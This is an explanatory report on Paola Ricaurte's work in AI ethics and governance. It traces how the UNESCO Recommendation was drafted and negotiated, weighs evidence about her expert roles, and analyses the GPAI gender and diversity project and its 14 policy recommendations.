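# Paola Ricaurte's work on AI ethics and governance at UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI

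## Who Paola Ricaurte is and which expert seats she has held

Paola Ricaurte Quijano is a professor of media and digital culture at Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university in Mexico. She studies who holds power over digital technology, and also campaigns and runs projects on the subject. Since 2020 she has sat on expert bodies that advise governments about artificial intelligence, at both UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation) in November 2021. GPAI brought governments and independent experts together from June 2020 and merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in mid-2024.

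Ricaurte was a fellow at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society in 2018–2019 and is now a faculty associate there. The centre's biography of her is the fullest account of her career. In 2020 she founded Tierra Común with the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejías. It is a network of academics, practitioners and activists who want to "decolonise" data, meaning to end the one-sided terms on which companies collect it. From 2020 to 2021 she co-chaired the Decolonial AI Manyfesto (the spelling is deliberate) with Sabelo Mhlambi and Jessica Fjeld, two fellows of the Harvard centre. Since 2021 she has led the Latin American and Caribbean hub of the Feminist AI Research Network, which supports women-led teams building AI tools for local communities. In its second phase, from 2025 to 2027, the hub is to grant 500,000 US dollars over two years, with support from Canada's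 International Development Research Centre. *Time* magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025.

In her decolonial critique, Ricaurte argues that AI continues colonial relations because it takes land, labour, data and knowledge from some peoples for the profit of others. She uses "assemblage" in *Data/AI Assemblages of Inequality*, the abstract of a 2024 keynote talk, to mean the whole shifting arrangement of power relations, governance structures, physical infrastructure and cultural habits that produces today's AI. She argues that this arrangement reinforces old imbalances of power in global governance, in the AI industry and its surroundings, and through the finished systems. She also coined "necrotechnopolitics" for the way AI systems reproduce violence on a large scale and so sustain capitalist, colonial and patriarchal structures. If she is right, a government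 that corrects a biased program has dealt only with the finished systems. The committees that write rules for AI, including those she has joined, are also part of the assemblage. The idea is too broad for a ministry to act on unless someone can turn it into specific demands.

### How UNESCO made the Recommendation

Experts wrote the first drafts of the UNESCO Recommendation, and governments then negotiated the text. The General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states, commissioned it in November 2019 and asked for a finished draft within two years. A UNESCO commission on the ethics of science had already pointed out that no global instrument covered the field, according to UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence*.

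In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 specialists to an Ad Hoc Expert Group for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. The pandemic kept them from meeting in person, so they worked online in smaller groups for six weeks. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May.

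UNESCO then opened the text to public comment from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revised version of 7 September, reports more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, about 500 more in workshops for citizens and interested groups, and over 50,000 comments in total. The experts revised the text substantially. In the May preamble, the sentence on the instrument's focus named human dignity and human rights, "including diversity, interconnectedness, inclusiveness and fairness". By September the experts had added gender equality, social and economic justice and the protection of ecosystems. All three are close to Ricaurte's concerns, though nothing ties her to the change.

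Governments took charge of the text in September 2020. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments, which the secretariat worked into the text in January and February 2021. UNESCO sent its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) to member states in March. Around 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observer delegations then met online in April and June. The April session covered only a small part of the text. To catch up, delegates spent more than 40 hours over 12 days in June on over 300 proposed amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021).

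In April, delegates could not agree whether the Recommendation dealt with "technological" systems, meaning machines alone, or "socio-technological" ones, which include the institutions and people around them. This distinction was central to Ricaurte's argument. In June they dropped the adjective and wrote only "AI systems". They also did not call access to information a right, although privacy kept that status. Russia objected unsuccessfully to the phrase "gender diversity". Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, but a large majority refused, arguing in part that the Recommendation was non-binding and everyone understood that national law would still apply.

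By UNESCO's count, 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by acclamation, without a recorded vote. The title page gives the adoption date as 23 November 2021, while UNESCO's web page on the process gives 24 November.

A UNESCO recommendation is weaker than a treaty and somewhat stronger than a declaration of good intentions. The operative clause of the experts' September 2020 draft recommends that states take "appropriate steps, including whatever legislative or other measures may be required", within their own constitutional practice. A state that ignores this advice does not break international law, but UNESCO's constitution requires governments to put any recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done. The tools UNESCO later built to help countries apply the text are also optional.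 During the negotiations, Russia wanted them available only "upon request", and other states replied that the words "interested Member States" already covered this.

### Whether she was one of the drafters

Ricaurte has held several UNESCO roles, but she very probably did not help to write the Recommendation. *Paola Ricaurte*, an undated biography from the Washington think tank Inter-American Dialogue, places her on the expert group for the implementation of the Recommendation, the AI Ethics Experts Without Borders network and the Women4Ethical AI platform. The biography that accompanies her 2024 keynote also lists the implementation group. The OECD's profile, *Paola Ricaurte Quijano*, and the Berkman Klein Center's profile omit that group but list the network and the platform. None of the four mentions the Ad Hoc Expert Group, whose 24 members wrote the Recommendation. Each is largely a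 list of committees, and someone who had helped to write the first global text on AI ethics would hardly leave that out of all four.

The partial membership record also suggests that Ricaurte was not a member. UNESCO's web page names nine of the 24 members, including the chair, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, and a vice-chair from Mexico, Constanza Gomez Mont. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* names a tenth. UNESCO chose the group for geographical balance, so a second member based in Mexico would be surprising, though not impossible. The complete list would settle the question, but no record found so far lists Ricaurte as a member.

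Some of the confusion may come from two expert groups sharing a name. World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* describes her as chair of the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) that prepared the draft and also as a member of "the AHEG working on implementing the Recommendation". UNESCO usually calls the later group the High-Level Expert Group on the Implementation of the Recommendation. A reader who saw "AHEG" next to Ricaurte's name could mistake her for a drafter.

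She might still have contributed from outside, through the regional meetings of summer 2020. UNESCO's draft gives the number of participants at those meetings but not their names, so it is unclear whether she did.

### How GPAI worked, and her place in it

Canada and France launched GPAI in June 2020 with 13 other founding members, including Mexico and the European Union. By 2023 it had 29 members, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), a summary of a conference session. GPAI had a council of ministers at the top, an executive council, a steering committee, and a separate body of experts. It divided the experts into four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris and a secretariat at the OECD gave them staff and technical help.

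Member governments nominated some of GPAI's experts, usually one or two for each group, and others put themselves forward. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) states that all members of that group "act with full independence", however they joined. The reports, including GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), therefore carry a notice that the opinions in them belong to the experts and do not necessarily represent the views of member governments. This arrangement allowed the experts to be critical but also let any government disregard them.

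The experts had less freedom in choosing what to work on. According to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2022), the steering committee encouraged the group to take up education and training, the experts proposed five projects for 2023, and the proposals then went to the council for approval.

Ricaurte entered GPAI through that group. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) lists her among the group's first 27 experts, with "Mexico" after her name. The label probably marks the government that nominated her, though GPAI did not say so explicitly. Carl Benedikt Frey, who worked at Oxford, is labelled "European Union", and every other label on the main list is a founding member. She joined a sub-group on training, led by Michela Milano of the University of Bologna, which was to assess and develop AI-based methods for teaching workers new skills, such as online courses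 and immersive learning.

She was still in the group a year later, when GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) appeared, and in November 2022. The 64 experts on the Responsible AI group's list for that month include three with "Mexico" beside their names, but not Ricaurte. That group's calendar for August 2022 has a "special presentation on technocoloniality", which is her subject, with no speaker named. She is on the group's 2023 list, so she joined in the roughly twelve months between the two lists. She took up the project on gender and diversity, for which GPAI readers mostly know her, in this group.

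Her UNESCO seats are harder to date because the evidence for them comes from biographies, not membership lists. The implementation group existed to help UNESCO develop "innovative tools and methodologies", according to a UNESCO flyer. Ricaurte named it in 2024, but it is missing from the Harvard biography, which covers events of 2026. She may have left, the group may have finished its work, or someone may have shortened the biography. AI Ethics Experts Without Borders advises governments on request, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). Her membership therefore shows that she was available to advise, but not which countries, if any, asked her to.

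| Body | Her position | Date on record | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group (drafting) | No record of membership | Group appointed March 2020 | Partial list of names from UNESCO |
| GPAI Future of Work Working Group | Member, training sub-group | November 2020 | GPAI, 2020 report |
| GPAI Future of Work Working Group | Member | November 2021 | GPAI, 2021 report |
| GPAI Future of Work Working Group | Member | November 2022 | GPAI, 2022 report |
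| GPAI Responsible AI Working Group | Not on the list | November 2022 | GPAI, 2022 report |
| GPAI Responsible AI Working Group | Member | 2023 | GPAI's Responsible AI list of 2023 |
| UNESCO implementation expert group | Member | 2024; start and end unknown | Keynote biography of Ricaurte; Inter-American Dialogue |
| UNESCO AI Ethics Experts Without Borders | Member | Current in the 2026 biography; start unknown | Berkman Klein Center |
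| UNESCO Women4Ethical AI | Member | Current in the 2026 biography; start unknown | Berkman Klein Center |

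## Her work on putting UNESCO's Recommendation into practice

All of Ricaurte's recorded roles at UNESCO concern what governments do with the Recommendation after adopting it. The adopted wording is already close to what she wants on most of the subjects she campaigns about. But the Recommendation is voluntary, and nearly every paragraph uses the word "should".

### What governments agreed to

In the Recommendation's preamble, member states concede that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics. Under paragraph 21, states should help those countries overcome their lack of infrastructure, skills and laws, and "never take advantage of" it. The most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced (paragraph 28). States should also ensure that poorer countries take an active part in international discussions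 of AI, for instance by funding their participation or guaranteeing each region an equal place, and should make travel easier for participants (paragraph 60). Research networks should give scientists from these countries a chance to lead as well as take part (paragraph 81).

The Recommendation has a separate chapter on gender (paragraphs 87 to 93). States should set aside public money for gender equality and include a gender action plan in national digital policy (paragraph 88). They should also work to eliminate gender gaps in pay, senior posts, education, access to technology and unpaid care work (paragraph 89). This is close to what Ricaurte calls substantive equality, meaning equality in people's actual conditions and not just identical treatment under the rules. States should steer public research funds towards programmes and companies with clear gender representation, and encourage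 private investors to do the same "through affirmative action principles" (paragraph 91). *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that UNESCO, unlike the OECD and the G20, puts gender at the forefront, and that it leaves governments less room for interpretation. The clause on setting aside public money is probably the most useful to campaigners, because anyone can check whether a ministry has a budget line.

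States should examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect human expression, since people may stop using endangered languages and local dialects (paragraph 95). Online courses on AI ethics should be available in local languages, including Indigenous ones (paragraph 106). Where relevant, states should respect Indigenous peoples' "self-governance of their data" (paragraph 47). Local and Indigenous communities should take part throughout the life of AI systems built for environmental protection (paragraph 85), but neither paragraph 47 nor paragraph 85 gives them the right to refuse a project.

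The environmental clauses are firmer. Governments and companies should assess and reduce the damage AI does, including carbon emissions, energy use and the extraction of raw materials for hardware (paragraph 84). If nobody can show that a system will work as intended, or that its safeguards justify using it, the precautionary principle "must be favoured". Where environmental harm is disproportionate, "AI should not be used" (paragraph 86). This is one of the few places where member states agreed that some uses of AI should not go ahead.

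The Recommendation calls for participation throughout. Governance should include many kinds of stakeholder (paragraph 54), marginalised groups should have a meaningful part in it (paragraph 47), and vulnerable people should help monitor the results (paragraph 132). But governments promised none of these groups a vote, so a ministry could hold one public meeting, change nothing, and still claim to have followed the Recommendation.

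### What negotiation changed

The passage on monopolies was originally much closer to Ricaurte's criticism of the AI industry. In paragraph 118 of the September 2020 draft that UNESCO circulated, the experts wanted states to prevent the "monopolization of AI systems" and to "regulate and intervene if such monopolies exist". They warned that poorer countries were more vulnerable to "exploitation by large technology companies".

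Under paragraph 120 of the adopted version, states should ensure competitive markets, "considering possible measures" against the "abuse of dominant market positions". In the draft, monopoly itself was the problem, but the final text allows a company to dominate a market as long as it does not abuse its position, and a government may consider measures without taking any. The warning about poorer countries no longer mentions the large technology companies and now concerns "the possibility of abuses of market dominance".

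But negotiators also added to the same paragraph that companies from countries with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export to countries that have none. A ministry in a country without an AI law can cite this against a foreign supplier, which may be more useful to it than a general clause about monopolies.

Other changes went in both directions:

| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
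| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | States apply the provisions | States apply them "on a voluntary basis" |
| Solidarity of advanced countries | An "obligation" (paragraph 28) | A "responsibility" (paragraph 28) |
| International law | A new legal framework for cooperation, with special attention to poorer countries (paragraph 85) | No such paragraph |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | Named in the clauses on dignity, inclusion and fairness (paragraphs 13, 19 and 28) | Not named; the lists end with "any other grounds" |
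| Indigenous data | No mention in the paragraph on participation (paragraph 47) | Respect for self-governance (paragraph 47) |
| Environmental precaution | Evidence that a system works or has adequate safeguards (paragraph 88) | The same, plus precaution and non-use (paragraph 86) |
| Comparing countries | A published index (paragraph 131) | No index (paragraph 131) |

Governments mostly weakened the clauses that would have bound them or exposed them to comparison, but they went further than the experts on the environment and Indigenous data. The change on sexual orientation is a real loss by Ricaurte's standards. Negotiators kept the words "gender diversity" despite Russia's objection but removed the more explicit references.

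### From the text to national policy

UNESCO relies mainly on two tools to turn these paragraphs into policy. The first is the readiness assessment (paragraphs 49 and 131), in which researchers review a country's laws, social and cultural conditions, science and education, economy and technical infrastructure. They look for gaps, and UNESCO then adapts its support to what they find.

The ethical impact assessment deals with a single AI system. A welfare agency that wants software to help decide who receives a benefit, for example, should try to predict its effects on human rights, workers, the environment and marginalised people before using it, and should let citizens take part in the assessment (paragraphs 50 and 53). Outside reviewers should be able to examine the algorithm, the data and the design. Every assessment should cover gender (paragraph 87), and developers should broadly test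 any system that may threaten human rights before selling it (paragraph 51). The experts' draft called for public authorities to open their assessments to the public. Governments added "where appropriate", which gives an agency some justification for withholding an unfavourable result.

The two assessments are probably the tools that the implementation expert group was to help develop. Ricaurte's biographies list her only as a member of the group and do not credit her with designing any part of either tool, and membership alone is weak evidence of influence.

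Her two other UNESCO seats are in networks that provide experts to help carry out the Recommendation. One is AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, whose advisers are on call. The other is Women4Ethical AI, which brings together specialists to advance gender equality, according to ITU. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, chaired it with Alessandra Sala. Sources disagree about when it began. GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference* dates it to the 63rd session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women, in 2019, whereas Digital Watch's *UNESCO spotlights the gender gap in the digital world at CSW67* reports that UNESCO introduced it at the 67th, in 2023. The later date is much more likely, since the platform exists to promote the Recommendation, which governments adopted in 2021.

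At the platform's conference in Paris in October 2024, one panel discussed how to apply "a gender lens" to readiness assessments. Its members included Elena Estavillo, who had led the assessment of Mexico.

### Mexico's assessment and Ricaurte's own proposal

If Ricaurte had worked on any readiness assessment, it would most likely have been Mexico's. Mexico's National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, which Senator Alejandra Lagunes promoted, asked UNESCO for technical help in June 2023. The organisers issued an open call and held 18 discussion groups on six themes, with legislators, officials, academics, companies and civil society. Estavillo and three colleagues from Centro-i, a Mexican research centre, applied the assessment method. UNESCO (2024) announced the result on 3 July 2024, after a presentation in the Mexican Senate.

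The main finding was that Mexico had no national AI strategy. UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) cites a Latin American index on which the country scored 2.78 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68. Mexico ranked second of 138 countries on the legal right to public information, but its government had not yet put open data into practice. Women made up only 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023. Estavillo's team recommended that Mexico map its AI sector, create a legal framework, design institutions to govern AI and then issue a national strategy.

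The assessment's acknowledgements do not name Ricaurte, and its bibliography has no entry under her name. UNESCO thanks more than 250 people and organisations without naming them, so she may have joined one of the discussion groups, but there is no good reason to list the assessment among her works.

About five weeks after the launch, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) published a proposal for Mexico, *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* ("Towards an artificial intelligence policy centred on human rights"), addressed to the country's president, legislators and judges. Its nine authors were experts whom Mexico had nominated to GPAI or Mexican members of the Feminist AI Research Network. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is better evidence of Ricaurte's views than a UNESCO report would be, although she wrote it with eight others.

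Ricaurte and colleagues argue that many countries of the Global South (roughly Latin America, Africa and much of Asia) supply natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers for AI, but have no leading role in governing it. They say Mexico should therefore decide which stage of the AI industry it wants to occupy, from collecting data to building finished products, and adopt a "sovereign" policy to do so. They want a national strategy with named institutions, budgets, indicators and compensation for harm. They also want public investment in computing capacity and data centres, limits on police and military use, and protection for workers at every stage of making AI. They think the people most likely to suffer from these systems should take part in decisions at every stage, on equal terms.

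This plan lists the UNESCO Recommendation as one of seven international standards with which Mexican policy should agree, alongside the UN's human rights conventions and its Sustainable Development Goals. This is a limited endorsement, because on this view a country can use the Recommendation to check its policy but must still decide for itself who owns the infrastructure, who pays and who takes part.

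A defender of the Recommendation could argue that it already contains much of the Mexican plan. Under the Recommendation, states should investigate harm and provide redress (paragraph 55), and they may regulate data generated in their territory or passing through it (paragraph 46). Public authorities should ask whether they need AI at all, and prohibit uses that would violate their human rights obligations (paragraph 57). These paragraphs give campaigners more authority to cite than a paper by nine experts, because 193 governments accepted them.

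This answer is convincing on rights and redress but less so on ownership and power. Negotiators removed the phrase "data sovereignty", which the Mexican authors use as a heading, but kept the regulatory power behind it. Under paragraph 59, states should foster access to digital infrastructure, which is a much weaker demand than public investment in it. A government could follow the Recommendation carefully and still rent all its computing capacity from foreign companies. The Recommendation also covers AI only "within UNESCO's mandate" and has no provisions on military use.

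### The Outlook Study and the report on inequalities

A team from the Women4Ethical AI platform prepared UNESCO's *Women for Ethical AI: Outlook Study on Artificial Intelligence and Gender* (2024), which the Berkman Klein Center lists among Ricaurte's key policy contributions. The centre introduces that list by saying she "co-led major policy initiatives", which could suggest that she led the study, but nothing else on record supports this. In its conference programme, UNESCO (2024) names Caitlin Corrigan and Eleonora Lamm as the study's presenters. Ricaurte very likely contributed in some way, but it is unclear how much, and the study's conclusions should not be presented as hers.

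Corrigan directs the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich. According to IEAI's *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference*, the team looked at women's low participation in AI, government policy on AI and gender, and the greater risks that AI poses to women and gender non-conforming people. Their case studies covered healthcare, the workplace, stereotyping by generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence. They made nine recommendations for carrying out the Recommendation's gender chapter. They presented UNESCO's two assessments as a starting point, and favoured considering ethics from the outset of system design and using "gender transformative" approaches, which aim to change the causes of inequality.

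The study's main policy finding, as GCED Clearinghouse reported after the launch, was that most countries had not dealt with gender equality in their AI policies, and that those which had were often "only scratching the surface". Neither account of the launch gives a number of countries. UN News (2026) later reported that 24 of 138 countries referred to gender in their national AI strategies and that 18 had substantive measures. If the 18 are among the 24, as they seem to be, three-quarters of the countries that mention gender have substantive measures. These figures fit the finding about most countries better than the finding about the rest, though the researchers may have defined "substantive" differently.

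At the launch, Ramos argued that technical fixes would not be enough and governments needed political commitment, concrete action and dedicated budgets. Ricaurte would presumably agree, but the resemblance does not show that she shaped the study, because anyone who had read paragraph 88 would agree too. UNESCO has since prepared a regional version for South Asia, which Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UNESCO Hosts Panel on Women in AI at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described as forthcoming. Its initial findings point to significant gaps between men and women in the workforce.

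The other UNESCO publication on Ricaurte's list is the report *AI and Inequalities*. Its title suggests a wider subject than the Outlook Study's, and one closer to the centre of her research. The Berkman Klein Center still lists the report as forthcoming on a profile page that includes news from July 2026, so UNESCO had probably not published it by then, unless the centre had not updated the entry. The centre does not specify whether Ricaurte is an author, an editor or one of many contributors.

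## Her work in the Global Partnership on AI

Ricaurte's role in GPAI is easier to establish than her role in UNESCO's publications, because GPAI named the people who led each project. She spent her first years there as an ordinary member of the Future of Work group, which studied organisations that had adopted AI. She then co-led a project on gender equality and diversity for the Responsible AI Working Group. As co-lead, she had far more influence over what the project studied and recommended.

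### The Future of Work group

In its first five months, the group collected examples of AI in the workplace. Its 27 experts, from 15 countries, used a questionnaire to ask organisations why they had introduced an AI system and whether workers had helped design it. They also asked how people and machines worked together, which ethical questions had come up and what had happened to jobs.

By November 2020 the experts had an overview of 53 cases, from which GPAI tentatively concluded that certain systems could improve employees' wellbeing, that AI worked best when it supported people instead of replacing them, and that industry needed to talk more with trade unions and employers' organisations. The evidence for the positive findings was thin. The experts had looked for varied cases rather than representative ones, and they acknowledged that many replies came from people committed to developing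 AI.

Ricaurte belonged to the six-person sub-group on training. She was not in the sub-groups on bias and on working conditions, though both topics were closer to her research.

In 2021 the group took on two projects. Yann Ferguson, a French sociologist, ran the catalogue of cases, and Mark Graham, a geographer at Oxford, led work on how employers could use AI while treating workers fairly. The training committee had some effect on the catalogue, because the group revised its questionnaire to reflect the aims of the committees on training, bias and human-machine interaction. Five students then interviewed companies in Canada, France, Italy and Spain, and the catalogue grew to 84 cases.

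The interviews showed that most experiments with AI had worked but that organisations had not continued them. One application for analysing incidents at a nuclear plant gave technicians more to think about than they could manage. Another, which detected bacteria in a dairy product, made it too complicated to decide who would be responsible for contamination. GPAI also warned companies against leaving workers' AI training to the designers of a particular system, since workers trained this way became less independent and less effective as co-designers. This finding is the closest to the subject of Ricaurte's sub-group, but the report does not credit any individual with it.

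Of the catalogue's 2020 cases, 54% came from Western Europe, 20% from North America, 15% from East Asia, 9% from South-East Asia and 2% from Eastern Europe, which leaves none for Latin America or Africa. The students' four countries did not fill that gap. Only one of the group's 34 experts in 2021 came from a trade union, compared with 25 from science and seven from industry. Ricaurte's next project aimed to consult many of the people this one had missed.

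### How the gender and diversity project worked

Ricaurte was one of twelve people, including two from the OECD and two from UNESCO, who proposed the project. She led it with Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. CEIMIA, GPAI's Montreal centre, helped manage it.

CEIMIA's *Towards real diversity and gender equality in artificial intelligence* sets out the project's ambitious original aims. The team planned to give GPAI's member governments concrete tools for including women and marginalised groups at every stage of making and using AI, and to demonstrate the results with internationally agreed indicators. It also planned to take an intersectional approach, considering how gender combines with race, ethnicity, disability and other factors in one person's life.

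The team began with a review of existing research. Three partner organisations then ran consultations in different parts of the world: Research ICT Africa, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, and Data-Pop Alliance, which works on data and development. The team also sought the perspectives of particular communities from people in civil society groups, such as Otto Mazariegos of Guatemala's National Association of Blind Persons and Nancy Gros-Louis McHugh of a First Nations health commission in Quebec and Labrador. It also collected "promising practices", existing projects that governments could learn from.

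The Indian organisation IT for Change helped develop the framework for analysing what participants said, according to *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, its own short account of the project.

Some press accounts describe this work as interviews, but the team called them consultations. Some were for a whole region and others for a specific group, and the team let people take part anonymously. The consultations could identify problems and proposals, but they were not a survey and could not show how common any opinion was.

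In its November 2023 progress report, the team said that few people had taken part and that too many of them were experts and highly educated people. This was a serious weakness in a project about people whom AI policy usually leaves out. A professor who studies discrimination against domestic workers may describe it accurately without sharing their priorities.

*AI for everyone*, a post on the OECD's AI website that explains the results, reports a total of more than 200 participants from over 50 countries, though the report puts the number at approximately 200. That is an average of about four people per country, too few to speak for all of its women, disabled people, migrants and Indigenous communities, however carefully the organisers choose them. The consultations are therefore good evidence that certain problems exist but weak evidence about which of them matter most.

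Mila and CEIMIA launched the finished report in Montreal on 26 November 2024, according to Research ICT Africa's *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024). Its full title is *Towards Substantive Equality in AI: Transformative AI Policy for Gender Equality and Diversity*. The two institutes called it the most comprehensive policy report on the subject to date, though they had helped produce it.

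### Why the team wanted more than unbiased data

In *AI for everyone*, Ricaurte and Prud'homme's team argued that inequality enters AI through its design, development and governance as well as its training data. People often attribute unfair AI to the data. For example, a recruitment system trained on past decisions that favoured men will probably favour men too. Better data is the obvious remedy, but the team argued that it leaves most sources of inequality in place.

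An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men qualify for a state benefit, and that software wrongly refuses 5% of the qualified applicants of each sex. The software treats both sexes equally on that measure. But if 900 of the men and only 500 of the women apply, because fewer women have internet access or the right documents, then 855 men and 475 women will receive the money. Better training data would not help the 500 women who did not apply.

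The team's goal of substantive equality would require closing the gap between 855 and 475. The ministry would have to find out why women were not applying, probably by asking them, and then pay to remove the obstacles. It might also learn that software was a poor way to run the benefit. The team therefore objected to simply "adding" marginalised groups to discussions about AI, and wanted policymakers to begin with communities and the technologies they need.

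IT for Change divides the approach into three parts, each with a corresponding right. Governments should remedy systemic disadvantage (the right to inclusion), give people a say in decisions (participation), and end the treatment of some groups as less worthy of respect (dignity). Besides hiring, inclusion covers measures such as dedicated budgets for AI that assists disabled people and intellectual property rules that stop private companies from taking control of shared data. This last measure is close to Ricaurte's decolonial critique.

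CEIMIA's plan for the project combined targeted measures to empower women, girls and marginalised groups with efforts to build equality into ordinary practice throughout the life of an AI system. The team wanted governments to do both. Either approach would be weak without the other. If a government paid for AI courses for Indigenous students but left its rules on buying software unchanged, the graduates could still face discriminatory systems in every public office. If it changed only the rules, few people from the affected communities would have the training to use them.

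### What the team recommended

*Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations* condenses the project's report into 14 key recommendations for officials who run national AI strategies, human rights and justice officials, and regulators. Isadora Hellegren Létourneau of Mila prepared the guide, and the project's co-leads, Ricaurte Quijano and Prud'homme, contributed to it.

| Aim | Recommendation | Example of a measure |
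| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusive design | 1. Involve marginalised groups in technical and other jobs | Affirmative action |
| Inclusive design | 2. Make institutions better at inclusion | Staff training and action plans |
| Inclusive design | 3. Permit the processing of special categories of data | Safeguards for social-sector datasets |
| Inclusive design | 4. Fund transformative research and design | Grants for feminist technology design |
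| Participation | 5. Promote public engagement | Citizens' assemblies, with a budget for participants' costs |
| Participation | 6. Develop skills among marginalised groups | Education programmes and networks |
| Participation | 7. Create legal rights to take part before decisions | Rights like those in the Aarhus Convention |
| Participation | 8. Protect collective rights over data and AI | Co-design with the groups concerned |
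| Accountability | 9. Establish a right to information about AI systems | Access to details of algorithms and data |
| Accountability | 10. Require human rights impact assessments | A mandatory assessment before deployment |
| Accountability | 11. Make public bodies answerable for their systems | Special rules for buying AI |
| Access to justice | 12. Strengthen liability for discrimination | Revised product liability law |
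| Access to justice | 13. Let equality bodies take action | Complaints without an identifiable victim |
| Access to justice | 14. Ease the burden of proof | Revised rules of evidence |

The third recommendation concerns "special categories" of data, which are sensitive facts such as ethnicity, health or religion that privacy laws often restrict. An agency that does not know which applicants are disabled cannot check whether its software refuses them more often. The same records could also help an agency to discriminate on purpose, so the recommendation depends heavily on its safeguards. Hellegren Létourneau and colleagues link it to measures protecting the "data and knowledge sovereignty" of Indigenous peoples and marginalised groups, which is stronger language than governments accepted at UNESCO.

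The seventh recommendation is modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty of the UN Economic Commission for Europe that gives the public a right to take part in environmental decisions. The tenth goes further than UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, because a government that followed it would legally require agencies to complete an assessment before introducing a system.

The recommendations on information and justice fit together best. A woman refused a loan by an automated system rarely knows how it treated other applicants, so she will struggle to prove discrimination. A right to information would let her learn which data and criteria the lender used. Revised rules of evidence would leave her less to prove, and an equality body could complain to a regulator even if no victim was willing to come forward. Legislators could enact each of these proposals without agreeing with Ricaurte's wider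 theory of AI and colonialism.

### How a ministry would carry out one recommendation

The fifth recommendation, on public engagement, addresses a problem the team had in its own consultations, which drew too few people, too many of whom had advanced education. A ministry that simply published a document and invited comments would probably get the same result.

Hellegren Létourneau and colleagues set out eight steps, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose a welfare ministry wants software to help decide who receives disability benefits. The ministry would first list the groups the software could affect, including those officials usually forget, such as feminist organisations and federations of disabled people (step 0). It would invite their representatives onto a committee before planning the system, and pay them for their time (step 1). Together they would set goals, a budget and a way of measuring progress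 (step 2), then work out which rights were at risk and why certain people usually had no say (step 3).

The most practical advice is in step 4, where the ministry should have specific budget lines for the costs of participation, including sign language interpreters, guide interpreters for deaf-blind people and interpreters of Indigenous languages. In step 5 it would send out easy-to-read material beforehand for people with no formal education or knowledge of AI, and make sure participants could attend safely. It would involve them in defining the problem as well as designing the software. These measures would probably have improved the team's own consultations.

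The ministry would review its laws in step 6. In step 7 it would test the software for bias, keep a public record of discriminatory results and tell participants how it had used their contributions. This last duty is a useful addition to the UNESCO Recommendation's general call for participation.

The ministry could still reject the participants' advice. The team did not specify how many committee seats should go to disabled people or whether they could stop the project. An enforceable right to take part would also depend on the seventh recommendation, which requires legislation.

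### How specific, measurable and costed the plan is

Some recommendations are much more specific than others. The proposal to let equality bodies complain without an identifiable victim is clear enough to draft as a legal clause, but "Invest in capacity building for institutional inclusion" could mean anything from an afternoon to a year of staff training. Some of the suggested measures are also hard to connect to their recommendations. For example, regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems within agreed limits, are listed under liability for discrimination with little explanation of how they would strengthen it.

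Measurement is a bigger weakness. CEIMIA had described a project that would show its impact with internationally agreed indicators, but Hellegren Létourneau and colleagues mostly leave governments to define their own. They suggest that the indicators should cover budgets and remedial action and reflect the priorities of marginalised groups. They do not propose standard indicators, such as the share of complaints that end in compensation or the proportion of public AI systems with a published assessment, so two governments could both report success while measuring different things.

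They also give no costs, although they repeatedly tell ministries to set money aside. *AI for everyone* points out that what governments can do will vary enormously with their laws, resources and technical capacity, which is a good reason not to publish one price for every country. But the team could have given a worked example for one consultation, with the cost of interpreters, travel and fees, which would have helped an official defend the budget.

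The guide lists its promising practices only as illustrations, and they do not show whether the measures work. They include an Indigenous training programme that Mila runs with a partner, a data justice guide from GPAI itself, and the Feminist AI Research Network, whose Latin American hub Ricaurte leads. These may be excellent projects, and the team knew them well, but readers needed independent evidence, such as how many of the programme's trainees found work in AI or whether a tool from the network had reduced discrimination anywhere.

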